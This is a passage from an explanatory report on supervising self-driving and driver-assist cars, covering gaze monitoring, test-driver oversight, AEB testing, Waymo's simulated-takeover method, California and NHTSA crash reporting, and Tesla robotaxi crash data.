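In this invented example, the driver misses about 16 percent if a monitor halves the time she looks away, and still misses 12 percent if it stops her looking away altogether. A monitor can only reduce the misses that happen because she isn't looking. How much it helps in practice depends on how many misses happen that way, which no one has measured well for either owners or test drivers.

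Drivers who are deep in thought tend to scan less and stare more at the middle of the road. The amended UN regulation therefore requires a warning if a hands-off driver's gaze stays fixed for a significant time, but it lets the manufacturer decide how long that is. A fixed stare is ambiguous on a straight, empty road, where there may be little else to look at.

Even what counts as watching is hard to define, because a supervisor needs to know what the car is about to do, and much of that information is on a screen. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 people in a simulator with a tablet that showed the speed limit, roadworks ahead and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings. Participants had no other task. They looked at the tablet for long periods while the car drove itself, but kept their eyes mainly on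 the road when driving manually.

Cai and colleagues simulated a Level 3 car, which does not need constant supervision, so Level 2 drivers may look up more. The conflict remains because Regulation 171's gaze rules treat the dashboard as irrelevant to driving. A driver who studies the display to understand the car therefore gets the same warning as one reading a message. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would count the dashboard as relevant for up to three seconds. A display at the base of the windscreen would reduce the problem, though it would be unclear whether the driver was reading the display or looking through it.

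### What an employer can add

A company testing an ADS can use every sensor described so far. It can also record the cabin for supervisors to review, send alerts to a control room and put a second person in the car. It can dismiss a driver who breaks the rules, while a carmaker can do little more than suspend a feature.

Each of Uber's test cars had a camera facing the driver, and the NTSB found that the company could have used it to check whether drivers were following procedures but rarely did. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but because it checked so rarely, that number is a minimum and doesn't show how common violations were.

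How often a company reviews its recordings makes a large difference. Imagine a driver who uses a phone on one shift in five and works 20 shifts a month. If a supervisor picks one shift in 50 at random and always spots a phone, the chance of catching the driver within a month is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 8 percent

Reviewing one shift in five raises it to 56 percent. Watching that much video would be expensive, but software can pick out the long looks downward so that a supervisor has only a few minutes of video to check. Vasquez looked down so often before the crash that almost any sample of video from that trip would have raised questions.

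Reviewing a trip afterward cannot prevent a crash on that trip. A real-time alert can bring the driver's eyes back to the road within seconds, so the one Uber added after the crash was more useful than better paperwork. Alerts are less reliable in a test car, where the job may require looking away. A gaze monitor could not easily have distinguished an Uber driver logging an event on the tablet from one glancing at a phone beside it. A company that wants its drivers to watch the road has to remove the tablet before it installs the camera, or the alarm will mostly go off when drivers are doing their work.

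A colleague in the passenger seat can tell, as software can't, whether the driver is tired, upset or absorbed in conversation, and can say something. But colleagues also make allowances for each other, and two bored people can distract one another. Recording video helps with both problems if both people know that someone will watch it.

### Privacy and the workplace

A camera pointed at a driver's face for hours can collect far more data than monitoring requires. The European Commission therefore forbids distraction-warning systems from identifying the driver and requires them to retain only the data they need, within a closed system. A monitor built this way can estimate gaze, sound a chime and discard the image. Keeping the images inside the car removes most of the privacy objection to cameras in private cars.

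Manufacturers benefit from keeping more recordings, which help them improve the software and defend against lawsuits. Owners have reason to be wary, since Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had for years shared recordings from customers' cars among themselves, including embarrassing ones, though these came mainly from outward-facing cameras. Requiring images to stay in the car unless there is a crash would protect owners without weakening the warnings.

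Test drivers cannot expect the same terms, because their employer has to be able to see whether they are watching the road. Pedestrian safety is a good reason to record them supervising the car, but not to record their breaks, listen to their private conversations or use the footage to rate their mood. The EU's AI Act already bans most software that infers emotions at work, but it does not treat detecting a driver's fatigue as inferring an emotion.

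A more practical difficulty is that punishment gives test drivers a reason to hide their lapses, as it did in China. If a company disciplines people for each alert, they will learn to keep their heads pointing forward, and the company will lose its best source of information about when attention fades. Airlines faced a similar problem with flight recorders, and many now analyse routine flight data without attaching pilots' names. A test company could respond to drifting attention with a break or a shorter shift, and dismiss drivers only for deliberate acts such as streaming a programme.

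Recordings can also protect a driver if his employer blames him for a last-second takeover, as one of the Chinese drivers feared would happen. Video of his eyes and hands, matched with the car's data, could show that he had been watching and had acted as soon as the car went wrong. But the company would need to keep the recording, and he would need a right to see it.

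## Testing the machine when a person is part of the system

An alert test driver makes road testing safer but also hides some of the system's failures, because crashes that the driver prevents don't appear in the crash record. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is easier to test because it has to work when the driver does nothing. A tester can drive at a dummy without braking or steering away.

### One AEB test, step by step

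The coming American AEB rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, describes its tests in enough detail for any well-equipped laboratory to repeat them. One test closely resembles the earlier example of a pedestrian between parked vans. A child-sized dummy, hidden at first by two parked cars, crosses from the right at 5 km/h while the test car approaches at a speed NHTSA chooses between 10 and 50 km/h.

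The testers warm the brakes, check that there is enough daylight, and bring the car up to speed in a straight line. At 50 km/h, the run starts about 56 metres, or four seconds, from the dummy's path. A motorised rig then moves the dummy so that it would meet the middle of the car's front end. The tester lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the car's warning, and then neither brakes nor steers. The run ends when the car stops or touches the dummy, and any contact, even at walking pace, is a failure.

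If the dummy comes into view two metres before it reaches the middle of the car's path, it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. The car would travel 20 metres in that time without braking. It needs 14 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so it must start braking one second before it would otherwise hit the dummy. That leaves about 0.4 seconds to detect the dummy, classify it and predict a collision.

Other runs use adult dummies that walk, stand or cross from the left, sometimes in near darkness. Others use a soft replica of a car that is stationary, slow or braking. A car that braked for everything would pass all of these, so the standard also includes runs in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road, or between two parked cars, and must not brake hard.

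Even some tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) include a driver's response. At up to 80 km/h (50 mph), the car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead without the driver braking. In the runs that go up to 100 km/h (62 mph), the tester presses the brake one second after the warning, with a set force too weak to stop the car in time, and AEB has to add the rest. Because the tester always responds in the same way, any difference in results between two cars comes from the cars.

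A pass shows that the car can stop for the test dummy on a dry track. It is weaker evidence that the car would stop for a child in a bulky coat at dusk, partly because carmakers know the tests in advance. This matters less for automatic emergency braking (AEB) because a driver is already watching the road, and crash statistics from millions of cars later show how well the system works off the track.

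### Why an ADS has to go into traffic

No list of test runs could cover everything an ADS has to handle. In one year of testing in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo's cars met a driver coming the wrong way late at night and another who swerved in front of a car and braked hard for no visible reason. Engineers can script such events once they have thought of them or seen them, so they drive in traffic to find more.

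A company can collect some of this experience without letting the machine drive. In what Brad Templeton calls shadow driving, a person drives a car fitted with the sensors. Engineers later run the software on the recordings and look for decisions that differ from the person's. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* points out that this comparison works only for one instant at a time. If the software would have steered left where the person went straight, the rest of the recording doesn't show what the software would have encountered.

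The machine has to drive during the test, and a person has to sit behind the wheel. When the person takes over, the recording shows what the person did next, but the engineers want to know what the machine would have done.

### From a takeover to a simulated crash

Waymo simulated what would have happened if the person had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and reports the results for one fleet. The method starts with the car's log, which contains its position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with everything its sensors recorded.

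When a test driver takes over, engineers load the recording into a simulation and let the driving software continue as if the driver had not intervened. They compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the paths never overlap, the car probably would not have collided with anyone.

An overlap is only a warning sign, because the other people on the road were reacting to what really happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the test car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind runs into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

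When the paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model sets that person's response time, counted from when events depart from what they expected, and limits how hard they can brake or swerve. Waymo has separate models for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the paths still meet, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact and what the car hit.

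Waymo then adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing later software. For the published figures, however, Waymo ran each simulation with the software the car was using that day. Engineers had studied these same takeovers to improve newer versions, so using those versions would have inflated the results.

The weakest part of the method is the model of other people. For the published results, it used one fixed response to each situation, though real drivers vary and some are looking at a phone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 takeovers, if one following driver in 100 would have reacted too late, the expected number of collisions is ten, but simulating a typical driver would produce none. Schwall and colleagues mention that models with a range of responses exist, but they chose the fixed one for simplicity and transparency.

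A single assumption can also decide the outcome of a simulation. In the simulation of the wrong-way driver, the Waymo car stops in its lane and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that someone driving like that was too drunk or tired to swerve. That assumption is cautious and counts against Waymo. But Waymo built the models and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot check how often its assumptions worked in its favor.

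### Twenty real contacts, or 47

Schwall and colleagues analyzed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with a test driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph. The cars did not drive without a test driver in heavy rain or dust storms.

The published total of 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, counts every touch, including one in which a pedestrian walked into the side of a stationary car. Eight of the 47, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Schwall and colleagues expected none to cause severe injuries, and they report that another road user broke a rule or made an error in all eight.

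The cars actually touched something 20 times. Two of those contacts happened after the test driver had taken over and would have been worse otherwise, so Waymo counted the simulated version instead. Counting only real contacts gives a rate of about one every 300,000 miles, but including the simulated ones raises it to one every 130,000. The test drivers did what Waymo wanted, but their interventions made the machine look more than twice as good as it was.

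In more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, Waymo's simulation produced no contact. If that percentage applies to the same fleet, the 27 takeovers that prevented a contact were among more than 27,000, or at least one takeover every 230 miles. The number of takeovers by itself is therefore a very poor guide to how many crashes the drivers prevented.

Waymo now runs large numbers of cars without test drivers, so it no longer needs to rely on simulated contacts to judge its service. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported on the first million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Arizona and California. The cars had 20 contacts, nine of which did no damage, and there were no reported injuries. Two were comparable to the crashes in a national database of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle needed a tow. Because all 20 contacts actually happened, counting them did not require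 a model of what would have happened without a test driver. Such simulation remains useful earlier, when a company has to decide whether it can take the driver out.

### California's disengagement reports

For years the best-known public numbers on self-driving tests came from California, which required every company with a testing permit to report its mileage and disengagements once a year. Under the state's definition, companies were supposed to count only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. Journalists divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

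In the reports for 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu came first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with about 13,000. Baidu's figure was based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, chance alone leaves a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Waymo's figure, based on 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, falls within that interval, so the two figures do not show which system was better.

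More data would not have made the ranking reliable, because each company decided for itself when safety had "required" a takeover. Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,000 miles in California, but its drivers took over at least once every 230 miles in Arizona the same year, if the arithmetic above is right. Different roads may explain a little of that gap, but most of it must come from which takeovers Waymo counted. Companies also chose where to test, and the same car would have fewer disengagements in a quiet suburb than in central San Francisco.

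The league tables also encouraged dangerous testing, because a company could improve its position by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Uber told its drivers to wait longer, but for other reasons.

California's DMV, which administered the rule, and Waymo, which reported under it, describe it differently. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo call California's definition narrower than their own, covering only certain safety-relevant events. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the department abolished the reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The wording of the regulation supports Waymo. The department may be describing what it received in practice, since a cautious company could report every doubtful case. Either way, the department concluded that the numbers gave no meaningful insight into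 safety.

### What California requires now

The regulations California approved in April 2026 replace disengagements with a narrower event, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last public draft, define it as a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure.

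The reports are monthly, and each entry gives the time, coordinates and cause in language a person without technical training can follow. Companies must also report the miles each car drove in automated mode and send the state the crash reports they file with the federal government. After any collision, they must keep at least the preceding 30 seconds of sensor data for three years. The failure and mileage reports become compulsory 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if the 120 days started on the day of approval.

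One clause in the text adopted by California DMV directly addresses the method that Waymo described. It requires companies to report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how it would have ended, so a company can no longer leave out a takeover because its own model found no crash. This is sensible, given how much depends on the model, but the state loses some information because it does not also ask for the simulation results.

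It is harder to say whether the new rule would cover silent failures. If the test driver in Tempe had been watching the road and had braked for Elaine Herzberg, Uber might have said that nothing had malfunctioned and that the driver had merely been careful. Its ADS had detected no fault and was predicting her path as its engineers had programmed it to. The California DMV says that the new rule is not meant to collect precautionary takeovers.

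The department could reply that the definition also covers driving that is "degraded or inhibited", and that the reporting form lists software problems and the actions of other road users among the causes. This second reading is better for safety. If companies adopt the first, the errors that most need a human supervisor will be missing from the public record, and the new counts will make the machines look even better than the old ones did. The industry asked for this measure in place of disengagements, so the department should publish examples of what it expects companies to report.

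### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

Few published sets of interventions include the distance driven, the reasons and a judgment of how serious each one was. One exception comes from Las Vegas, where the German company Vay trains people to drive cars from an office. The remote driver sits at a steering wheel in front of three screens, and a safety driver in the car can override with the pedals or the steering wheel. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 183 interventions over 14,291.65 km of training, about one every 78 km. Hans worked for Vay's safety department at the time.

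The trainees drove in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph. They averaged only 21 km/h, so 78 km took about three and a half hours. In the 183 cases, the safety driver stepped in because of the remote driver's error. Hans and Adamy left out technical failures and cases that other road users caused, so safety drivers took over more often than once every 78 km.

They later sorted the cases from video by cause and severity. In at least 104, another road user would have had to react, but without an emergency manoeuvre, or the car would have committed a minor offence such as rolling past a stop sign. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. The scale also has classes for interventions that were unnecessary because the remote driver was already responding correctly.

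*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), a companion paper on the same data, breaks the causes down by experience. The distances in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Main causes | Cases | Trainees with under 200 km | Trainees with 200 to 800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to road users or obstacles | 69 | One every 84 km | One every 508 km |
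| Drifting out of the lane | 41 | One every 122 km | One every 1,451 km |
| Braking too late for a sign or signal | 35 | One every 153 km | One every 1,270 km |

Trainees seem to have improved very quickly. Some of the apparent improvement may be due to trainees leaving, because all 25 contributed to the first 200 km but only 16 to the last 300 km. If the weakest trainees left early, the average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

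The supervised drivers were human, so most of this does not transfer to an ADS. A trainee who brakes late is still learning to judge distance on a screen and to brake without feeling the car slow down. An ADS does not gain skill with every kilometre. It usually changes when engineers install new software, which may make it worse. It would probably also make a different mix of errors.

The safety drivers' work is more comparable. Like Vasquez, they had to monitor the driving and decide within seconds whether to step in. They had the advantage of hearing from the remote driver what he was about to do, so they could intervene when the car did something else. But the announcements could also mislead, because a supervisor who hears "stop sign" has good reason to relax. In 25 of the 27 cases in which a trainee braked too late for a sign or signal, the trainee had seen it and called it out. Similarly,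 an ADS may show a pedestrian on its display and still not brake for her.

Vay's record-keeping is the part of its approach that carries over best to testing an ADS. Vay recorded distance by level of experience, and a company testing an ADS could record it by software version. The company could also grade every takeover by severity and put unnecessary ones in a separate category, which California's old reports never did.

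The data would still have two gaps. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the errors would have led to real danger without the safety driver, and they ran no simulations like Waymo's. The data, like Wang and Zhou's clips, also leave out errors that nobody corrected. The figure of one intervention every 78 km measures how often supervisors acted, so using it as the error rate means assuming that they caught every error.

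### How many miles are enough

Simulations and severity grades are attempts to get more out of each mile. The need for them becomes clear from what miles without a crash can prove on their own. Suppose that crashes of some kind happen at random at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, rn comes to about 3, and the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is

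r < 3 ÷ n

Templeton puts the rate for human drivers at roughly one death per 80 million miles, which is close to official American figures. To show with 95 percent confidence that an ADS is no worse, a company would need to drive 240 million miles (3 × 80 million) without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a slightly lower death rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

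| Event | Templeton's rough rate for human drivers | Miles without one needed to show the ADS is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reported to the police | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million |
| Accident with an injury | 1 per 2 million miles | 6 million |
| Death | 1 per 80 million miles | 240 million |

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles without a death. By the formula, that rules out only a rate worse than one death per two million miles, about 40 times the human rate. The first million miles without a driver had no reported injuries, which rules out only a rate worse than one injury per 333,000 miles, still six times Templeton's figure for people. Both results are likely with a very safe car, but also with a rather dangerous one.

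An ADS that is twice as safe as people would also probably fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 240 million miles, so its chance of causing none is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. A company whose ADS has caused one death needs about 380 million miles in total to reach the same bound.

Minor crashes add up much faster than deaths, but a drop in minor crashes may not mean a proportional drop in deaths. Schwall and colleagues found that on American urban roads with limits of up to 45 mph, rear-end collisions make up 34 percent of all police-reported crashes but only 5 percent of fatal ones. Crashes in which a car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist account for 2 percent of all crashes and 33 percent of fatal ones. If an ADS got better at keeping its distance from the car in front but slightly worse at seeing pedestrians, it could halve its minor crashes and still cause more deaths.

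The formula also assumes that the system being tested stays the same. Companies replace their software every few weeks or months, so a clean record of 240 million miles would be spread across dozens of versions. Testers can reasonably count the older miles if each version is at least as good as the last, but the testing is partly meant to find out whether it is.

With a person on board, there is a further correction. The crash record then gives the joint failure rate, which includes only the errors that the person failed to catch. If m is the share of dangerous errors that the person misses, a clean record puts the bound for the machine alone at

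machine's rate < 3 ÷ (n × m)

If test drivers miss one in 20 potentially fatal errors, then 240 million supervised miles without a death show only that the machine alone would kill fewer than one person per four million miles. That limit is 20 times the human rate, and most companies have not tested for that many miles.

A record of supervised miles directly measures how safe the car and its test driver are together. Templeton treats the two as one system and argues that if it is as safe as an ordinary driver, a test programme puts the public at no more risk than pizza delivery does. Their combined safety is the right measure for deciding whether testing may continue, but not for deciding whether the car can drive without the test driver.

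### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla claims that its customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In November 2025 it began publishing separate crash figures for the system. It reported about five million miles between major collisions, broadly those violent enough to set off an airbag, compared with an American average of about 700,000 miles. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This is fair, because otherwise the total would leave out crashes in which the driver took over just before impact.

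On these figures, cars using the system go about seven times as far between major collisions. This may be partly because Tesla's cars are relatively new. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and that choice alone can produce a large gap. In a hypothetical example, drivers crash once every two million miles on easy roads and once every 250,000 on hard ones, and a supervised system makes no difference to either rate. If all driving is half easy and half hard, the average is one crash every 440,000 miles. If owners use the system for a mixture that is 80 percent easy, they crash once every 830,000 miles with it on, which makes the system look almost twice as safe as the average.

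Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made a correction of this kind for Tesla's older system in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2021). Tesla had reported far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than in Teslas with only crash-avoidance features active. Owners used Autopilot mostly on motorways, and when Goodall adjusted for this and for drivers' ages, the advantage largely disappeared. He had to estimate both adjustments from outside data because Tesla did not publish its own. His result does not apply to the newer system, which people also use in cities, but Tesla's crash figures for that system are open to the same objection until the company releases enough detail to test it.

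Suppose, generously, that the figures are entirely fair. They would then show that a Tesla with the system on and an owner watching has a major collision every five million miles. The machine's own rate depends on how many collisions the owner prevents:

| Share of would-be major collisions that owners miss | Machine alone |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | One every 2.5 million miles |
| 14 percent | One every 700,000 miles, the average Tesla gives for US drivers |
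| 5 percent | One every 250,000 miles |

This calculation is crude because it treats every collision as a machine error that the owner failed to correct, although other drivers cause some of them. If owners catch more than about 86 percent of the errors that would otherwise end in a major collision, the machine alone is worse than the average American driver. The published figure is consistent with a percentage above or below that, and readers can't work out the actual percentage from Tesla's totals.

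Independent testing confirms that a driver and the software together can perform much better than the software alone. AMCI Testing, a car-evaluation company, reported in September 2024 that its drivers had to intervene more than 75 times in about 1,000 miles with the system, or about once every 13 miles. The software has changed a lot since then, and Waymo's simulations suggest that most interventions like these would not have prevented a crash. Still, a reader could not tell from a figure of five million miles between major collisions that a person had been intervening anywhere near that often.

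The combined safety record of car and owner still matters, because Tesla sells a system that requires supervision and that record is what a buyer or a pedestrian should care about. A fair test would compare the same owners on the same sorts of road with the system on and off. Better still, Tesla could switch a feature on for a random half of its customers a few months before the rest and compare crashes per car between the two halves. The owners' choice of when to use the feature would then not bias the comparison. Carmakers already release software in stages, so this would require little more than a delay for some customers.

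To support a claim about the machine, Tesla would have to do roughly what Waymo did in 2020: log the takeovers, simulate what the car would have done, and publish the simulated contacts, preferably with enough detail for others to check the models. Sorting the cases would take a lot of work because owners take over for many reasons, including impatience. But Tesla can already record what its cars perceived and planned, and NHTSA has demanded timelines of that information for the crashes and traffic violations it is investigating.

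## Moving the supervisor out of the driver's seat

Companies that want to sell rides in self-driving cars plan to do without the test driver eventually, and they usually make the change in stages. They move the supervisor to the passenger seat, a car behind, or a desk in another city. In each place, the supervisor loses some of a driver's view, controls or time to react.

### What the person can still do

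A human monitor in the front passenger seat sees nearly the same road as a driver, though in an American car she has a poor view along the left side. She can usually stop the car but has no pedals. Stopping is the right response when a pedestrian steps out ahead, but it works badly when the car has turned into an oncoming lane, because the car then stays in that lane.

An employee in a following car sees the back of the test car and very little of what is in front of it. He can notice that the test car has drifted or taken the wrong lane, and he can radio a stop command if the company has fitted it with a receiver. He will not see a child step out from between parked vans in time to act. He is more useful when the test car gets stuck and someone has to move it.

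Remote workers see camera images after a slight delay and cannot feel the car brake or touch a kerb. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice when it cannot work out how to continue, and the ADS goes on driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. An assistant might confirm that a road is closed and suggest a way round, while a remote driver would steer the car round the closure.

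| Supervisor's place | View | Controls | Added delay | Errors the person can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front passenger seat | Most of the road, less on the far side | Usually a stop command | Very little, with a hand on the button | Those that stopping can cure |
| Following car | The test car's rear and little ahead of it | A radio stop command, if fitted | The radio link, plus seeing hazards late | Wrong lanes, erratic driving, a stalled car |
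| Desk, remote assistance | Camera images | Answers and suggested routes | Seconds or minutes, after the ADS sends a request | Mostly those that the ADS recognises as trouble |
| Desk, remote driving | Camera images | Steering, brake and accelerator | The network delay, on every action | Slow errors, while the person is connected |

An assistant normally looks at a car only after the ADS has sent a request, and the ADS sends no request when it fails without detecting the failure. If it drives towards a pedestrian it has not detected, nobody in the office will know until after the crash.

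### One second at 10 and 40 mph

Remote driving adds delay twice, since the video takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to get back. Suppose the two add up to one second, which is a long delay for a good connection. The car then covers an extra distance of

extra distance = speed × delay

The other columns of the table assume a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples.

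| Speed | Extra distance in one second | Stopping distance, driver in the car | Stopping distance, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4.5 m | 8 m | 13 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 18 m | 50 m | 68 m |

During a one-second delay at 10 mph, the car travels about one car length, which a careful operator can allow for on an empty street. At 40 mph it travels nearly four. In the case of the pedestrian between parked vans, anyone supervising the car at 50 km/h had a little under two seconds to start braking, so a one-second delay leaves less time than a person needs to respond. A more typical delay of a quarter of a second would still add 4.5 metres to the stopping distance at 40 mph.

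The delay also makes steering harder, because the operator responds to where the car was a moment ago and may overcorrect. The United States has no common limit on this delay. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that delays varied across seven companies and that each seemed to decide for itself how much was unsafe.

### Where Tesla's monitors sat

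Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, carrying invited riders in Model Y cars. Accounts of the human monitors in the cars differ. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that they sit in the front passenger seat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a monitor "behind the wheel" in two Austin crashes, and Electrek describes one with a finger on a kill switch.

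On ordinary trips in Austin in 2025, Tesla's monitor sat in the passenger seat. Riders' videos from the first days show the monitor there, often with a hand on the door. Observers concluded that Tesla had turned the door-release button into a stop control. The centre screen also had commands to pull over or stop in the lane. In September 2025 Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless cars, an employee sat at the wheel on every trip. Engadget's description therefore fits some of Tesla's trips, but probably not the first of those two crashes, in July 2025.

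Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter highly critical of the company. Videos showed another Tesla following some of these cars. Tesla removed monitors gradually, and they were still on board in both of the Austin crashes it reported for March. In April it began driverless service in Dallas and Houston (OECD, *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston*, 2026). The service started very small, and tracker data that Electrek cited in the summer showed seven active cars in Dallas and three in Houston.

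On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. A monitor in one cannot take over in the usual way, because the car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, and whether it had done so by treating some of them as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA is rewriting those standards for cars without controls, but it told Axios that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes (*Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026).

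### What the crash filings contain

The federal order on crash reporting also covers robotaxis. Their operators must report crashes that cause an injury or damage above a threshold, but they do not have to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for mileage.

Tesla's crash total stood at 14 in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Asianet Newsable reported 17 in the data to mid-May, and the total rose to 22 in July and 36 in September. By November it had reached 43, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The publisher says it wrote that article with AI and then edited it, but Motorhead counted the same number in NHTSA's data.

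Until May 2026, Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the first 17. In eight of those crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while the Tesla was stopped. Remote drivers caused two. In the other seven, the ADS was driving when the car touched something, including a metal chain, a dog, a wooden pole and the side of a parked tow truck.

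A monitor was in the car all 17 times. Several were contacts that a passenger-seat monitor is badly placed to prevent. When the car squeezed past the tow truck, its left mirror, on the side the monitor could see least well, hit the truck's bed. The filings cannot show how many worse crashes the monitors prevented, and Electrek noted in 2025 that Tesla had published no figure.

Motorhead divides the 43 crashes into 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without, all 24 since May 2026. The split may be off by one or so, since AutoGuide reports a monitor aboard a Cybercab that hit a pothole in August. Motorhead also reports nearly two million driverless miles through September, or about one crash every 83,000 miles. Jacobs calculated one every 55,000 miles for 2025, when monitors were on board. The software, the cities and the streets all changed in between, so the lower rate doesn't show that the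 cars do better alone. The filings also don't show that crashes became more frequent once the monitors left.

Tesla reported in October that its cars had driven 3.11 million miles without a monitor and without an injury. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an injury-free record of that length would rule out only rates worse than one injury per million miles, about twice Templeton's figure for human drivers. There may also have been an injury. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September filing from Dallas in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 mph. One of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care, but nobody has verified this. The mileage is odd too, since Motorhead's figure and Tesla's can both be right only if the fleet drove more than a million miles in about two weeks.

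### Crashes under remote control

The first two remote-driving crashes happened in Austin with a monitor on board. In July 2025 the ADS failed to move off, and the monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

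These monitors were now supervising a person in an office instead of the ADS. A monitor who has just asked an expert for help has good reason to expect the expert to steer correctly, but at 8 mph the car travels 3.6 metres for every second the monitor waits to intervene. Tesla does not say in its descriptions whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

The third crash happened in May 2026, when a remote driver was backing up the ADS on a dead-end road in Houston. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that this was the first time Tesla had marked the driver as remote in the filing. Two more crashes followed in August, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. One car touched a parked SUV in Dallas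 at 0.4 mph, and another touched a dumpster in an Austin alley at 1 mph.

Network delay can hardly explain the Dallas contact, since a car at 0.4 mph moves only 18 centimetres in a second. A poor view of the gap beside the car is a more likely cause. If so, a faster connection would not help much, but more cameras near the bumpers might.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeats the point in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This was inevitable, because a company files a crash report only after a crash. Electrek also acknowledges that Tesla has not disclosed how often its remote drivers take control, so the five crashes could have come from 50 interventions or from 50,000.

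Motorhead reports that all five crashes still appear in NHTSA's data with the ADS "verified engaged", although a person was driving. Anyone who uses the total of 43 to measure the software should subtract them.

### Eight Cybercab crashes in two files

By November Tesla had reported eight crashes of Cybercabs, but only four are in NHTSA's file for automated driving systems. All four happened in Austin at 5 mph or less. The other four involved Cybercabs with steering wheels, pedals and test drivers, and Tesla filed them as Level 2 crashes. One of these was a collision with another car at 53 mph on a motorway in Philadelphia, with unknown injuries. Another, in Austin, sent someone to hospital.

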